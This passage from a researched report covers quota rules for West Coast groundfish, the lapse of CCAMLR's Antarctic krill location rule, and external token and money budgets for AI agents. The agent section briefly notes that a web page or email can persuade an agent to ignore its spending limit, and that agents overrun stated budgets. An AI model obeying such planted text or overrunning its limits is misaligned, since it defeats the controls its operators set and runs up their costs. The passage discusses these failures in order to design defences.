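σ (sigma) measures how far such estimates tend to be from the truth, on a logarithmic scale. With σ at 0.36, the true limit is within a factor of about 1.4 of the estimate roughly two times out of three. The other term, z, depends on the accepted chance that the quota exceeds the true limit. It is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. For a chance of 50%, z is zero and there is no margin, while for 40% it is −0.253.

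Suppose the estimated limit is 100,000 t and managers accept a 40% chance of overfishing. If σ is 0.36, the quota is 100,000 × exp(−0.253 × 0.36), or about 91,300 t. If σ is 1, it falls to about 77,600 t. The table gives the results for other levels of risk and information.

| Quality of the data | σ | Quota at 45% chance (t) | Quota at 40% (t) | Quota at 30% (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (before 2019) | 0.36 | 95,600 | 91,300 | 82,800 |
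| Good (since 2019) | 0.5 | 93,900 | 88,100 | 76,900 |
| Moderate | 1 | 88,200 | 77,600 | 59,200 |
| Poor | 2 | 77,800 | 60,200 | 35,000 |

A committee of scientists sets σ. The council, which proposes quotas for federal waters off the West Coast, chooses the accepted chance, up to a limit of 45%. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) explains that the council can use its choice only to make the quota more cautious, because the law gives the scientists the final say on the maximum. This prevents the old habit of picking from the top of a range. Because the accepted chance is recorded as a separate number, a minister can no longer present a preference for risk as an interpretation of the science.

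Other American councils accept different levels of risk. The council for Alaska's waters allows a risk of up to 49%, and several others allow no more than 40%. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists 30% as the default for one class of stocks.

All these figures are hard to reconcile with the 1995 agreement's standard. If the rate for maximum sustainable yield is a limit, and the risk of crossing a limit must be very low, a 45% chance is far too high. Cutting the chance to 5%, with σ at 0.5, would require a quota of about 44,000 t instead of 93,900 t. The agreement doesn't bind the United States for stocks that stay in its own waters. One year of slightly heavy fishing also does much less harm than letting a stock fall below its minimum size, which the 40-10 rule is meant to prevent. Still, the American margin is a small reduction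 from the best estimate and leaves a large risk of overfishing.

### How scientists estimate σ

A stock assessment's margin of error describes only how well one model fits one set of data. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) compared the estimates that repeated assessments of 17 West Coast stocks gave for the same year. The assessments' own margins averaged 18%, but the estimates differed from one another by 37%, or 0.36 on the logarithmic scale.

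Estimates varied widely even for well-studied stocks. Scientists had assessed Pacific whiting 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The calculated error was most misleading for shortspine thornyhead, another long-lived bottom fish. Its latest assessment put the error at only 9%, the joint lowest of the 17, yet its successive assessments differed more than those of any other stock. A new assumption about which sizes of fish the nets catch had caused most of the change. Ralston and colleagues also note that modellers fix more of the unknown values in advance for poorly known species, which can paradoxically make the calculated error smaller.

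They called 0.36 a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasting the stock and choosing the best harvest rate, as well as the effects of climate and other species. The council used it anyway from 2011. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommended raising it to 0.5, after new work measured errors in the overfishing limit itself instead of in stock size. The committee simply doubled this figure for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with poor data.

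The committee also made σ grow with the age of an assessment, by 7.5% of its starting value each year. At an accepted chance of 40%, the cut for a well-studied stock rises from 11.9% in the first year to 19.1% in the tenth. As with the whaling procedure's phase-out, older information leads to a smaller quota. A new assessment restores the original margin, but adding recent catches to an old one does not.

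### Errors the margin doesn't cover

Managers know from the accepted chance how often a quota will be too high, but not by how much. At a 40% chance with σ at 0.5, there is about a 5% chance that the quota is at least twice the true limit. This rises to 17% with σ at 1 and 27% with σ at 2, although all three quotas have the same 40% chance of being too high. In the logistic model, a fleet that keeps taking twice the best share eventually wipes out the stock. A later assessment may correct the error before then, but scientists assess the stocks with the worst data least often.

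The formula also works only if estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates of stock size were 11.5% too high on average. If the overfishing limit is too high by the same proportion, a quota with a nominal 40% chance of overfishing has an actual chance of about 52% when σ is 0.36, so an ordinary bias eliminates the whole margin. For a collapsed stock whose size scientists have overestimated by a factor of two, the chance is about 95%. Using a larger σ helps a little, but it is better to measure the bias and correct for it before applying any margin.

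Recent revisions to overfishing limits have been far larger than the safety margins. The limit for sablefish, a valuable deep-water species, was 39,085 t in 2025, and the council allowed a catch 6.5% below that. The draft limit for 2027 is 14,935 t, which is 62% lower. Some of the drop may reflect a real decline in the stock. But if most of it corrects an earlier error, the 2025 quota was more than twice what it should have been.

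### Catch forgone

Estimates can also be too low, in which case the fleet gives up fish it could have caught safely. The combined draft limit for rougheye and blackspotted rockfish in the northern area rose from 233 t in 2025 to 947 t in 2027, and the limit for quillback rockfish off California rose from 2 t to 13 t. West Coast fishermen say their industry is in crisis and have asked for smaller safety margins. Between 2020 and 2025, the quota fell by 58% for canary rockfish and by 68% for shortspine thornyhead.

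The safety margin explains only a small part of those cuts. In 2025 it lowered the canary rockfish limit of 647 t by 42 t, and the 40-10 rule removed another 34 t. For thornyhead, according to the joint staff report, the latest assessment put the overfishing limit much lower than before. Most West Coast quotas also go largely unused. In 2024 the fleet caught less than half the quota for 31 of 42 stocks and stock groups.

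A small quota for one species can stop a boat from fishing for others, because one net catches several species. In 2015 a boat accidentally caught so much canary rockfish in a single haul that it exceeded its share of the quota. The boat could not fish under the quota system again until 2017, although a new assessment had already found more canary rockfish than scientists had thought.

The council's staff have examined a proposal to raise the maximum accepted chance of overfishing from 45% to 49.9%. For a well-studied stock with a limit of 100,000 t, this would raise the highest possible quota by about 6%, from 93,900 t to about 99,900 t, and leave almost no safety margin. The scientific committee would first have to confirm that it did not need to raise σ in response.

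Managers are sometimes more cautious than the default rule requires. Yelloweye rockfish has only just recovered from overfishing, and the rule would double its quota from 56 t in 2025 to 113 t in 2027. In its preliminary decision, the council preferred to set the quota at 85 t for two years.

### When governments override the rules

In many countries a minister can set a quota above the scientific advice, as Canada's did for cod in 1989. ICES has no power over quotas, and fisheries ministers from EU member countries negotiate the final figures. By contrast, an American council cannot set a catch above the level its scientific committee recommends (Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council, 2015).

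The US government can still suspend other parts of the rule. The Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2026) records a January 2026 emergency measure that raised that year's quotas for canary rockfish, shortspine thornyhead and petrale sole. For canary rockfish, the measure suspended the 40-10 cut even though the stock was below 40% of its unfished size. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Evaluation of Emergency Rule Criteria for Proposed Emergency Rule* (2025) supported the changes on the grounds that updated projections showed more fish than the 2023 assessments had, and that the low quotas had hurt the fleet more than expected.

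The council then proposed to leave out the canary cut in 2027 and 2028 as well. Its analysis projects that the stock will be at 35.1% of its unfished size in 2036 without the cut and 35.3% with it. This comparison uses only the main version of the model. The full assessment in 2023 had also tried a pessimistic version, in which the stock fell below the 25% threshold even with the cut in place. Under the FAO guidance, scientists should examine a decision under each plausible account of the stock, but nobody repeated the pessimistic version for the new projections before the council relaxed the rule.

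A limit can also fail, even without a change in policy, because officials don't enforce it in time. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) describes a fishery that NOAA Fisheries, the responsible federal agency, was supposed to close. The agency did not issue the regulations on time, and for nearly a month boats fished at an unsustainable level on a stock that had been overfished for decades. Ocean Conservancy campaigns for stricter limits, but the late closure is a matter of record.

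### Whether the reforms worked

The American figures are fairly good. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 42 of the 263 stocks of known status as overfished (16%). Fleets were catching too much from 23 of 372 stocks (6%). The country had rebuilt 51 stocks since 2000, and catches from about 91% of all stocks stayed within their annual limits in 2024. On the West Coast, fleets exceeded a limit in only six of about 570 cases between 2011 and 2024.

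Half of the 522 managed stocks have no known status, however, so the true share of overfished stocks could be quite different. Rebuilding has also slowed. Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026) reports that 52 stocks had been rebuilt as of 2025, only one more than a year earlier, and that the number of overfished stocks remained at 42. It cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans were stable or shrinking. NOAA Fisheries replies that warming water, lost habitat and disease can hold back a stock's recovery even when boats catch much less.

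According to *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026), the FAO classes 62.4% of the world's fish stocks as sustainable, down from 64.5% in its previous report. Part of the drop comes from new methods and newly included stocks. Large stocks do better than small ones, and 72.6% of the world's landings come from sustainable stocks. Most of these classifications depend on stock assessments, so the real figures may be lower if assessments of depleted stocks are too optimistic.

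The best evidence for the reforms is the difference between regions. Wyke (2025) reports that 92.7% of stocks are sustainable in the northeast Pacific, which includes the waters off Alaska and the US West Coast. In the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where fishing pressure is higher and management weaker, the 2026 figure is 45.7%. More than 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, which the FAO partly credits to the precautionary rules of the international tuna commissions.

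These comparisons cannot show how much of the difference is due to quota rules. Regions with strong management tend to be richer and to have fewer boats relative to the available fish, and both would help stocks even without a safety margin. Governments also choose which stocks to manage well. Manuel Barange of the FAO told Mongabay (*Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026) that valuable stocks like tuna attract money for assessments, while setting up the same management for a cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling".

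A simulation can separate the effect of caution from the effect of wealth by applying different rules to the same stocks. Hill's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* describes a 2019 study in which Memarzadeh, Britten, Worm and Boettiger used the histories of 109 fish populations to estimate how they grow and die. The researchers then searched for the catches that gave the best results across many possible futures, allowing for errors in the present estimate and for later changes. The share of stocks predicted to recover by 2050 was up to 30% higher than under the usual methods.

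The program's objective was high catches over the long run, with no separate instruction to be cautious. It kept fishing light under uncertainty because a collapsed stock yields nothing for years. This partly answers the complaint about lost catch, since some of the fish that a cautious manager leaves in the sea add to later catches. The size of the benefit depends on the population model and on whether fleets stay within the program's limits.

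## Antarctic krill: a provisional ceiling where wider effects are unknown

The rules described so far protect the animals that fishermen or whalers catch. Antarctic krill, crustaceans about the size of a paper clip, are so abundant that the fleet takes only about 1% of them a year. The greater concern is for the penguins, seals and whales that eat krill, because nobody has a reliable model of how much krill these predators can lose from a particular feeding ground. Managers therefore rely on a provisional ceiling on the total catch. Until 2024 they also limited how much the fleet could catch in each area.

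The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the rules for krill fishing. Its members, 26 countries and the European Union, decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a new measure. Almost all krill fishing takes place in the southwest Atlantic, which CCAMLR divides into four subareas: 48.1 around the Antarctic Peninsula, 48.2 around the South Orkney Islands, 48.3 around South Georgia and 48.4 around the South Sandwich Islands.

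### The catch limit and the trigger level

CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) sets a catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes a season for the four subareas combined. However, their combined catch may not exceed a trigger level of 620,000 tonnes, about 11% of that limit, until CCAMLR has divided the full limit among smaller areas. Because CCAMLR has never done this, the effective limit is 620,000 tonnes.

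CCAMLR (2025) describes the model used to set the catch limit. Scientists run many simulations of 20 years of fishing, drawing the starting stock and the supply of young krill at random from plausible ranges. They find two harvest rates. At the first, the spawning stock has a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its typical unfished size at some point in the 20 years. At the second, the median stock at the end of the 20 years is 75% of that size. They multiply the lower rate by the estimated weight of the stock, which was 60.3 million tonnes when CCAMLR adopted the present limit in 2010. The limit is 9.3% of that weight.

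This rule leaves more krill in the sea than half the unfished stock, the level that gives the largest catch in the logistic model. But it treats the four subareas as one pool, so it would allow the same 5.61 million tonnes whether boats spread out across the region or crowded around a few penguin colonies. The 20% test also suits krill badly because their numbers vary so much. According to a CCAMLR working group, the chance of falling below 20% may exceed one in ten even without fishing, in which case no harvest rate could pass the test.

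### Where 620,000 tonnes came from

In 1991, when CCAMLR first limited the catch in these waters, its members worried that the fleet might take its entire catch from a small part of the region. They agreed to set separate limits for smaller areas if the total catch passed 620,000 t. They got this figure by adding up the largest catch the fleet had ever taken from each subarea.

The record catches came in different years, so their sum was higher than the fleet's total catch in any one year. Recent figures in CCAMLR's fishery report show the same effect. From 2000 to 2024, the best seasons were 164,641 t in subarea 48.1, 209,754 t in 48.2 and 156,920 t in 48.3. Those add up to 531,315 t, while the largest total in any one season was 498,350 t.

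The trigger level therefore reflects what boats once managed to catch in each place, not how much krill there is or how much the predators need. Scientists later corrected the historical catches, which raised the sum to 676,303 t, but CCAMLR kept the original figure. It also left that figure unchanged through three revisions of the modelled limit.

| Year | Modelled catch limit (t) | 620,000 t as a share of it |
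|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1,500,000 | 41% |
| 2000 | 4,000,000 | 16% |
| 2007 | 3,470,000 | 18% |
| 2010 | 5,610,000 | 11% |

In 2007 CCAMLR made the 620,000 t a firm ceiling, called the trigger level. Modelling studies published after the 2010 increase suggested that the risks to the ecosystem may rise substantially as catches grow from the trigger level towards the full limit. The trigger level was probably the safer of the two limits, even though it was cruder and nobody had updated it.

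### A cap for each subarea

The ceiling alone would let boats take all 620,000 t from one subarea. In 2009 CCAMLR added a rule on where the catch could be taken. A later version, *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2021), states that the rule is meant to protect predators, especially land-based ones, from disproportionate harm. Penguins with chicks, for example, have to find food within reach of the colony.

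The rule allowed no more than 25% of the trigger level from subarea 48.1 (155,000 t), 45% each from 48.2 and 48.3 (279,000 t each) and 15% from 48.4 (93,000 t). The shares add up to 130% so that boats could move as the krill shifted from year to year, while the total limit stayed at 620,000 t.

Judging by the catch records, the rule appears to have worked as intended. In every season from 2013 to 2024, the fleet took between 143,000 and 165,000 t from subarea 48.1, close to the cap. Over the same period, the total catch more than doubled, from 216,050 t to 498,350 t, and nearly all the growth was in the other subareas.

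The caps applied to whole subareas, so fishing could still be concentrated in one part of a subarea. In 2020, about 103,500 of the 157,000 t caught in subarea 48.1 came from the Bransfield Strait, a channel beside the Peninsula, between April and September.

### How the location rule lapsed

The trigger level has no expiry date, but the location rule did. The 2021 version would expire at the end of the season unless members agreed to update or replace it. They extended the rule by one year at a time in 2021, 2022 and 2023, while scientists worked on a better system. The deadline presumably helped to keep that work moving. But because CCAMLR decides by consensus, it also let any member end the rule by not agreeing to renew it.

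At the October 2024 meeting, most members wanted a package that combined higher catch limits near the Peninsula, a finer division of the catch and a marine protected area. CCAMLR's preliminary record shows that China objected to tying the fishing rules to the protected area, while Russia considered the whole package scientifically and legally unjustified. When the talks failed, the chair proposed extending the old rule for another year, but members could not agree on that either.

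China called the expiry "a natural outcome of its text" and thought it might not change fishing drastically, because sea ice and the industry's voluntary closed zones already constrained the boats. ARK, an association of krill fishing companies, considered the expiry a step in the wrong direction. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that China and Russia blocked the renewal. The United States and Australia later said that one member, which they did not name, had blocked it.

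### The 2025 season

The next season's catches moved sharply towards the Peninsula.

| Subarea | 2024 catch (t) | 2025 catch (t) | Former cap (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1 (Antarctic Peninsula) | 164,641 | 359,266 | 155,000 |
| 48.2 (South Orkney Islands) | 176,789 | 260,630 | 279,000 |
| 48.3 (South Georgia) | 156,920 | 5,022 | 279,000 |
| Total | 498,350 | 624,918 | 620,000 |

The total grew by 25%, but the catch in subarea 48.1 grew by 118%, to 2.3 times the former cap. Boats passed 155,000 t there during May and took another 204,000 t before the season ended. CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months early, because the fleet had reached the trigger level for the first time. (The fishery report misprints the year as 2026.)

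CCAMLR's Scientific Committee, which advises the members, concluded that the increase near the Peninsula could not have happened if the old rule had still been in force. It added that sea ice and krill's patchy, changing distribution may also have affected where boats went. With data from only one season, it is not possible to tell how much of the increase would recur in a different year.

Voluntary restraint did not replace the rule. Chile told the 2025 meeting that its companies had left subarea 48.1 when the catch there reached 155,000 t, but those companies take only a small part of the fleet's catch. According to CCAMLR's record of that meeting, some members recalled that ARK had promised to keep to the old distribution and that this had not happened. China replied that every vessel had respected ARK's voluntary closed zones. Those zones close certain waters but don't limit the catch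 elsewhere in the subarea.

The fleet exceeded the ceiling by 4,918 t, or 0.8%. Ships report their catch for each five-day period and have two more days to send the figures. In July they caught about 3,300 t a day, so the overshoot equaled about a day and a half of fishing. At that pace, they could catch about 23,000 t in the seven days from the start of a reporting period to the deadline for its report.

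That is less than 4% of 620,000 t, but it would be almost half of a 50,000 t limit for one small area if the whole fleet gathered there. Dividing the catch limit among smaller areas therefore requires closer monitoring, and CCAMLR's members have acknowledged that its secretariat would need more capacity. The reported total is also uncertain because it leaves out krill that escape through the nets and then die.

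### Another early closure

The 2026 season ended on 12 August, again because the fleet had reached the trigger level. According to the industry's account in The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026), boats worked across about 1,000 km of subareas 48.1 and 48.2 and took nearly 90% of the Peninsula catch after 1 April, outside the penguin breeding season. The companies also keep boats out of about 74,000 km² around penguin colonies from October to mid-March.

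The timing matters because winter fishing does not compete directly with penguins feeding chicks. The timing matters less for predators that stay near the Peninsula in other months. The article gives no tonnage for each subarea, so it is unclear whether the catch was less concentrated than in 2025.

### Whether the total is what matters

The industry mainly argues that the ceiling is tiny compared with the stock. A large survey in 2019 estimated about 63 million tonnes of krill, and the ceiling of 620,000 tonnes is less than 1% of that. Matts Johansen, chief executive of the Norwegian krill company Aker BioMarine, cites the early closure in 2026 as evidence that the management system works. Russia points out that the modelled limit, which CCAMLR also considers precautionary, is far above the trigger level.

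The present catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes may be too high a benchmark for judging the trigger level. It assumes a harvest rate of 9.3%, but in 2022 the Scientific Committee endorsed a rate of 3.38% for subarea 48.1, based on more recent data about young krill. Applied to the 60.3 million tonnes estimated for all four subareas, the new rate would give a catch limit of about 2 million tonnes, and the trigger level would be 30% of the limit instead of 11%. This is only a rough comparison, because the committee endorsed the rate for one subarea.

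Critics worry more about where boats catch krill than about the total catch. Mongabay's *Norway's proposal to double krill harvests raises tension at Antarctic conservation summit* (2025) explains that the areas the old rule protected have the densest krill and are the main feeding grounds for the animals that depend on krill. Walters likewise says that a catch spread over a broad area and a whole season may put less stress on wildlife than the same catch from a few important places.

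Suppose a strait holds 5% of the region's krill and the fleet takes its entire catch there. A catch of 1% of the regional stock would then remove 20% of the krill in the strait. Currents bring in more krill, so the real depletion would be smaller, but the regional percentage doesn't show how much smaller. That depends on how fast the new krill arrive and when the predators need to feed.

In 2025 the Scientific Committee stated that the trigger level alone was "not precautionary" because the catch concentrates locally. It saw an urgent need for an interim rule to spread the catch out. China argued that fleets naturally gather where fishing is good and that the concentration in 2025 had caused no ecological harm. Other members objected that nobody had defined concentration or measured its effects.

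There is little direct evidence of harm. The committee noted that measures of how tightly boats cluster do not show how fishing affects the ecosystem. Russia cites a 2020 research cruise as evidence that fishing was unlikely to affect krill or their predators in the traditional grounds near the Peninsula. The 2025 catch in subarea 48.1 was only about half of the 668,101 t that scientists had calculated as a possible limit, but they assumed that boats would spread the catch across smaller areas and both halves of the year.

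China's claim that the fishing did no harm is hard to check, because CCAMLR is still working out how to monitor predators well enough and how to pay for it. Under the FAO's precautionary guidance, weak monitoring is a reason for more caution, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to fish without a location rule. This supports restoring some limit on where boats fish, but does not show that the old percentages were right.

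### Norway's proposal

Norwegian ships took just over half of the 2025 catch. That year Norway proposed to remove subarea 48.1 from the trigger level and give it its own limit of 668,101 tonnes, with 500,769 tonnes for the other three subareas. The total would be about 1.17 million tonnes, nearly twice the present ceiling.

The plan would divide the Peninsula catch among five smaller areas and between summer and winter:

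limit for one area in one season = krill in subarea 48.1 × 0.0338 × share

The shares add up to 1 and are smaller where the fishery and feeding predators overlap more. The Bransfield Strait in summer, for example, would get a small share. The trigger level was meant to stay in place until there was a division of this kind, which the plan would provide for subarea 48.1. The plan also includes areas closed to fishing for all or part of the year.

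The figure for the other three subareas has a much weaker basis. Their former caps add up to 651,000 t, and dividing that by 1.3 to remove the old rule's built-in flexibility gives 500,769 t. About 43% of the proposed total would therefore still be based on the catches that produced the 1991 number.

Some members thought the plan premature without secure funding for monitoring, and some objected to the large catch it would allow in the Gerlache Strait, another channel beside the Peninsula. Chile opposed any increase in the total without the protected area. Britain proposed a smaller step that would keep the 620,000 t ceiling and set new caps, including 248,000 t for subarea 48.1. Under a second version, that cap could rise to 395,000 t over three years, with more monitoring. Many members would have accepted renewing the old rule while work continued, but others called that a retreat from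 the best available science.

The protected area has some support from the krill industry. Aker BioMarine's *CCAMLR 2025* (2025) backs the proposal, although the protected area would close nearly 70% of the area where the company operates. The company's harvesting partner also wants a formal rule to spread the catch, instead of relying on where krill and boats happen to go each year.

The October 2026 meeting ended without new krill rules or protected areas (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Key members agreed to hold an extra meeting before the next annual session, in 2027 (Eco News, 2026, *The Tide Is Turning*). The need for consensus has kept the ceiling from rising, but it has also kept the location rule from returning. When the new season opened on 1 December 2026, boats could again take the full 620,000 t from a single subarea.

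## Limits on what agents consume: tokens, money and steps

The krill fleet overshot its ceiling by about a day and a half of fishing, partly because ships report their catches days late. Anyone who caps an agent's tokens faces a similar but shorter delay, because the number of tokens used is known only when a call to the model finishes. Resource budgets are still the easiest kind to enforce, because the agent's calls can go through software that counts them.

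### Counters outside the model

Instructing an agent to spend less than five dollars doesn't reliably limit its spending. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt. An agent may also read a web page or email that persuades it to ignore the limit. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* therefore recommends putting the limits in separate software that the agent cannot bypass.

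Before each call, that software checks the totals for the agent's current cycle of reasoning and acting, for the task and for the day. The limit per cycle catches a single runaway loop. The limit per task catches a request that takes far too many ordinary steps, and the daily limit catches sustained high spending across many tasks. AWS also recommends slowing an agent's calls as the daily total nears its limit, so that heavy but normal use doesn't end in a sudden stop.

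A daily limit would have contained the $47,000 bill that two looping agents reportedly ran up in 2025, but the evidence for that bill is second-hand. Ye and Tan took it from a Tech Startups article, and Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, reports that the story first appeared on Medium. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such bills. ZenML warns that the account is also a sales pitch, and cites no independent confirmation. The weekly costs in the account, $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, add up to $25,658, which leaves about $21,000 unexplained.

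The failure is plausible, whatever it cost. The agents spent about $18 a day in the first week. A daily cap of $180, ten times that, would have limited eleven days of looping to about $2,000.

A check between calls cannot stop a call that is already running, as with the ten-cent cap in Avilla's tutorial. Developers can limit the overshoot by setting a maximum length for each reply.

### Reserving the cost before a call

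*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software between agents and the things they use, such as files, outside services and the language model. Before a call to the model, this layer reserves the most tokens the call is allowed to use, and it refuses the call if that amount doesn't fit in the remaining budget. Afterwards it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest.

Reservations matter most when several agents share a budget. Suppose 10,000 tokens remain and two agents are each about to make a call that could use up to 8,000. If the software only checks the balance, it lets both calls through, and together they may use 16,000. If it reserves 8,000 for the first call, only 2,000 are left and the second agent has to wait. But reservations also tie up tokens the call doesn't use. If the first call takes only 1,500 tokens, there was room for both.

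If the system loses contact before a call returns but can confirm that the call never started, it releases the reservation. If the call may have started and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. It doesn't repeat the call automatically, because the first attempt may have worked and repeating it could, for example, send the same payment twice.

Zhang warns that the counters do not measure money. The system counts a call once even if it takes several attempts to reach the provider, so the bill may not match the count. In tests, the system completed all 33 tasks without taking an unauthorised action, but those results mainly concern permissions and are weak evidence about the accounting.

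### Charging sub-agents to their parent

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents. If each sub-agent received a fresh allowance, an agent could escape its budget by delegating. Agent libOS prevents this by charging whatever a sub-agent uses to that sub-agent and to every agent above it. When an agent starts a copy from a saved state, the system reserves the copy's budget from the parent's budget.

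Ye and Tan divide the budget before work begins. They hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and share out the rest equally, by expected difficulty or on request. If they divide it by difficulty, each sub-agent has a weight, and

sub-agent's budget = (total − reserve) × its weight / sum of all weights

Suppose three sub-agents with weights of 3, 2 and 1 share a budget of 100,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are held in reserve. The sub-agents get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first finishes after using 35,000, its unused 10,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 20,000 for any agent that runs short.

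### Four experiments with limits

Ye and Tan tested their approach in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two lightweight Google models. The first three compared agents with and without limits, and the fourth compared tight limits with looser ones.

| Task | With limits, or tighter limits | Without limits, or looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | 3,461 tokens on average, 52.9% solved | 34,606 tokens on average, 60.0% solved |
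| Research by three agents, 50 topics | Quality scores with a standard deviation of 1.75 | Standard deviation of 9.07 |
| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality | One agent never submitted an answer |
| Logic puzzles, 50 problems | 70% solved with no extended reasoning and 8 seconds | 86% solved with medium reasoning and 30 seconds |

In the coding experiment, one agent wrote a program and another tested it and asked for changes. The pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and saw how much of each they had used. For comparison, they also ran with no token cap and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average token use by 90% and its standard deviation from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200, a 525-fold drop in variance. In the uncapped runs, the standard deviation was twice the average, so a few runaway sessions probably used a large part of the total.

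The variance in token use with limits is too small for any of the 70 runs to have reached the 50,000-token cap, so the saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls and from telling the agents about their budget. The agents made half as many calls, and the average call shrank from about 3,800 tokens to about 770. Calls may have been shorter because the agents could see the budget and wrote less, or because a shorter exchange leaves less text to reread. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

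The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with limits and 42 without. This difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of that size. Results on the logic puzzles also suggest that tight limits can reduce the number of correct answers when a task needs more thought.

In 50 trials of the research experiment, Ye and Tan found no breach of the rule that the budgets given to the three agents add up to no more than 100,000 tokens. A program can guarantee this by simple addition. Keeping each agent within its share is harder. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A reservation before each call is meant to prevent such an overshoot. Most of the large difference in quality scores came from one failed run without limits. When Ye and Tan left that run out, the variance with limits was only 1.4 times lower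 than without them.

### Whether models can forecast their own spending

A developer could also ask the agent to forecast how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts with five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. All but one of the companies that made them have since released newer models, which might forecast better.

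The tests covered a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, repairs to real software and managing a simulated warehouse. Each model first worked through a task without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed the record one step at a time and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. It could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget.

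Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting. The correlation was about 0.35, which means that a linear relationship with ability would explain about 12% of the variation in forecast quality. Lin and colleagues describe this figure in one place as the correlation with how often the range contained the true cost, and in another as the correlation with how well models predicted success. On the search questions, Opus solved the most tasks, 75.8%, but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet solved 71.1%, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

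For every model on every kind of task, forecasts were more often too low than too high, so a budget based on the agent's own forecast will often run out early. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most changed that prediction only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model labeled the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask for a forecast at every step, so the net savings would be smaller.

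Training helps more with predicting success than with the harder task of predicting cost. After training on worked examples from the box puzzle, a small Qwen model's accuracy in predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after a further round of training by trial and error, its cost ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task also lost most of their improvement on another, so a developer probably cannot train one forecaster and use it for every kind of task.

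### Sharing one budget among several tasks

An agent with several tasks also has to decide how to divide its budget among them. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order, and a single budget covered all six. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. Some tests limited the length of the model's output, while others let it use tools and limited the number of actions.

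Each model's division of a shared budget among problems was compared with the division that would have produced the most correct answers, calculated from separate runs on each problem at several budget levels. Six models, two budget levels, three subjects, and tests with and without tools gave 72 comparisons. The best division in hindsight beat the model's own in 71 and tied in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

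This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had to divide the budget before knowing how difficult each problem would be. The calculation also used only five runs at each budget level and may have favoured divisions that happened to get lucky runs. A simpler comparison is with an equal split, which, at the larger budget and without tools, beat three of the six models according to the paper's summary, or four according to its detailed results. That test favours the equal split because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share. But it still suggests that some models gain little from dividing the budget themselves.

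With the smaller budget and no tools, models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with about 17% under an equal split. The order was random, so the first problem was no more likely than the others to deserve the extra effort. With tools and the smaller budget, when four of the six models missed a problem that fit within the budget, it was most often because they had used the budget on other problems. With the larger budget, four of the models most often stopped after making partial progress.

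Wang and colleagues also tried making the agent take a first look at every problem before spending more on any one. In programming, this helped all three models they tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. In abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered Hy-3's average from 1.22 to 0.48. They think the rule works best in programming because the agent can use failed tests to see which problems need more work, but learns little from a quick look at an abstract puzzle. Separate allowances for each task would at least keep the first task from using up the whole budget, but a fixed equal split fails when the shares become too small to solve anything.

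### Behaviour as a budget runs out

Most of these experiments measure how well agents use a budget. An agent about to run out may also take different risks. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this with a mathematical model in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. The agent has a balance that rises with each gain and falls with each loss, and it must stop when the balance reaches zero. It knows the odds and chooses whatever gives the highest expected total over a fixed number of rounds.

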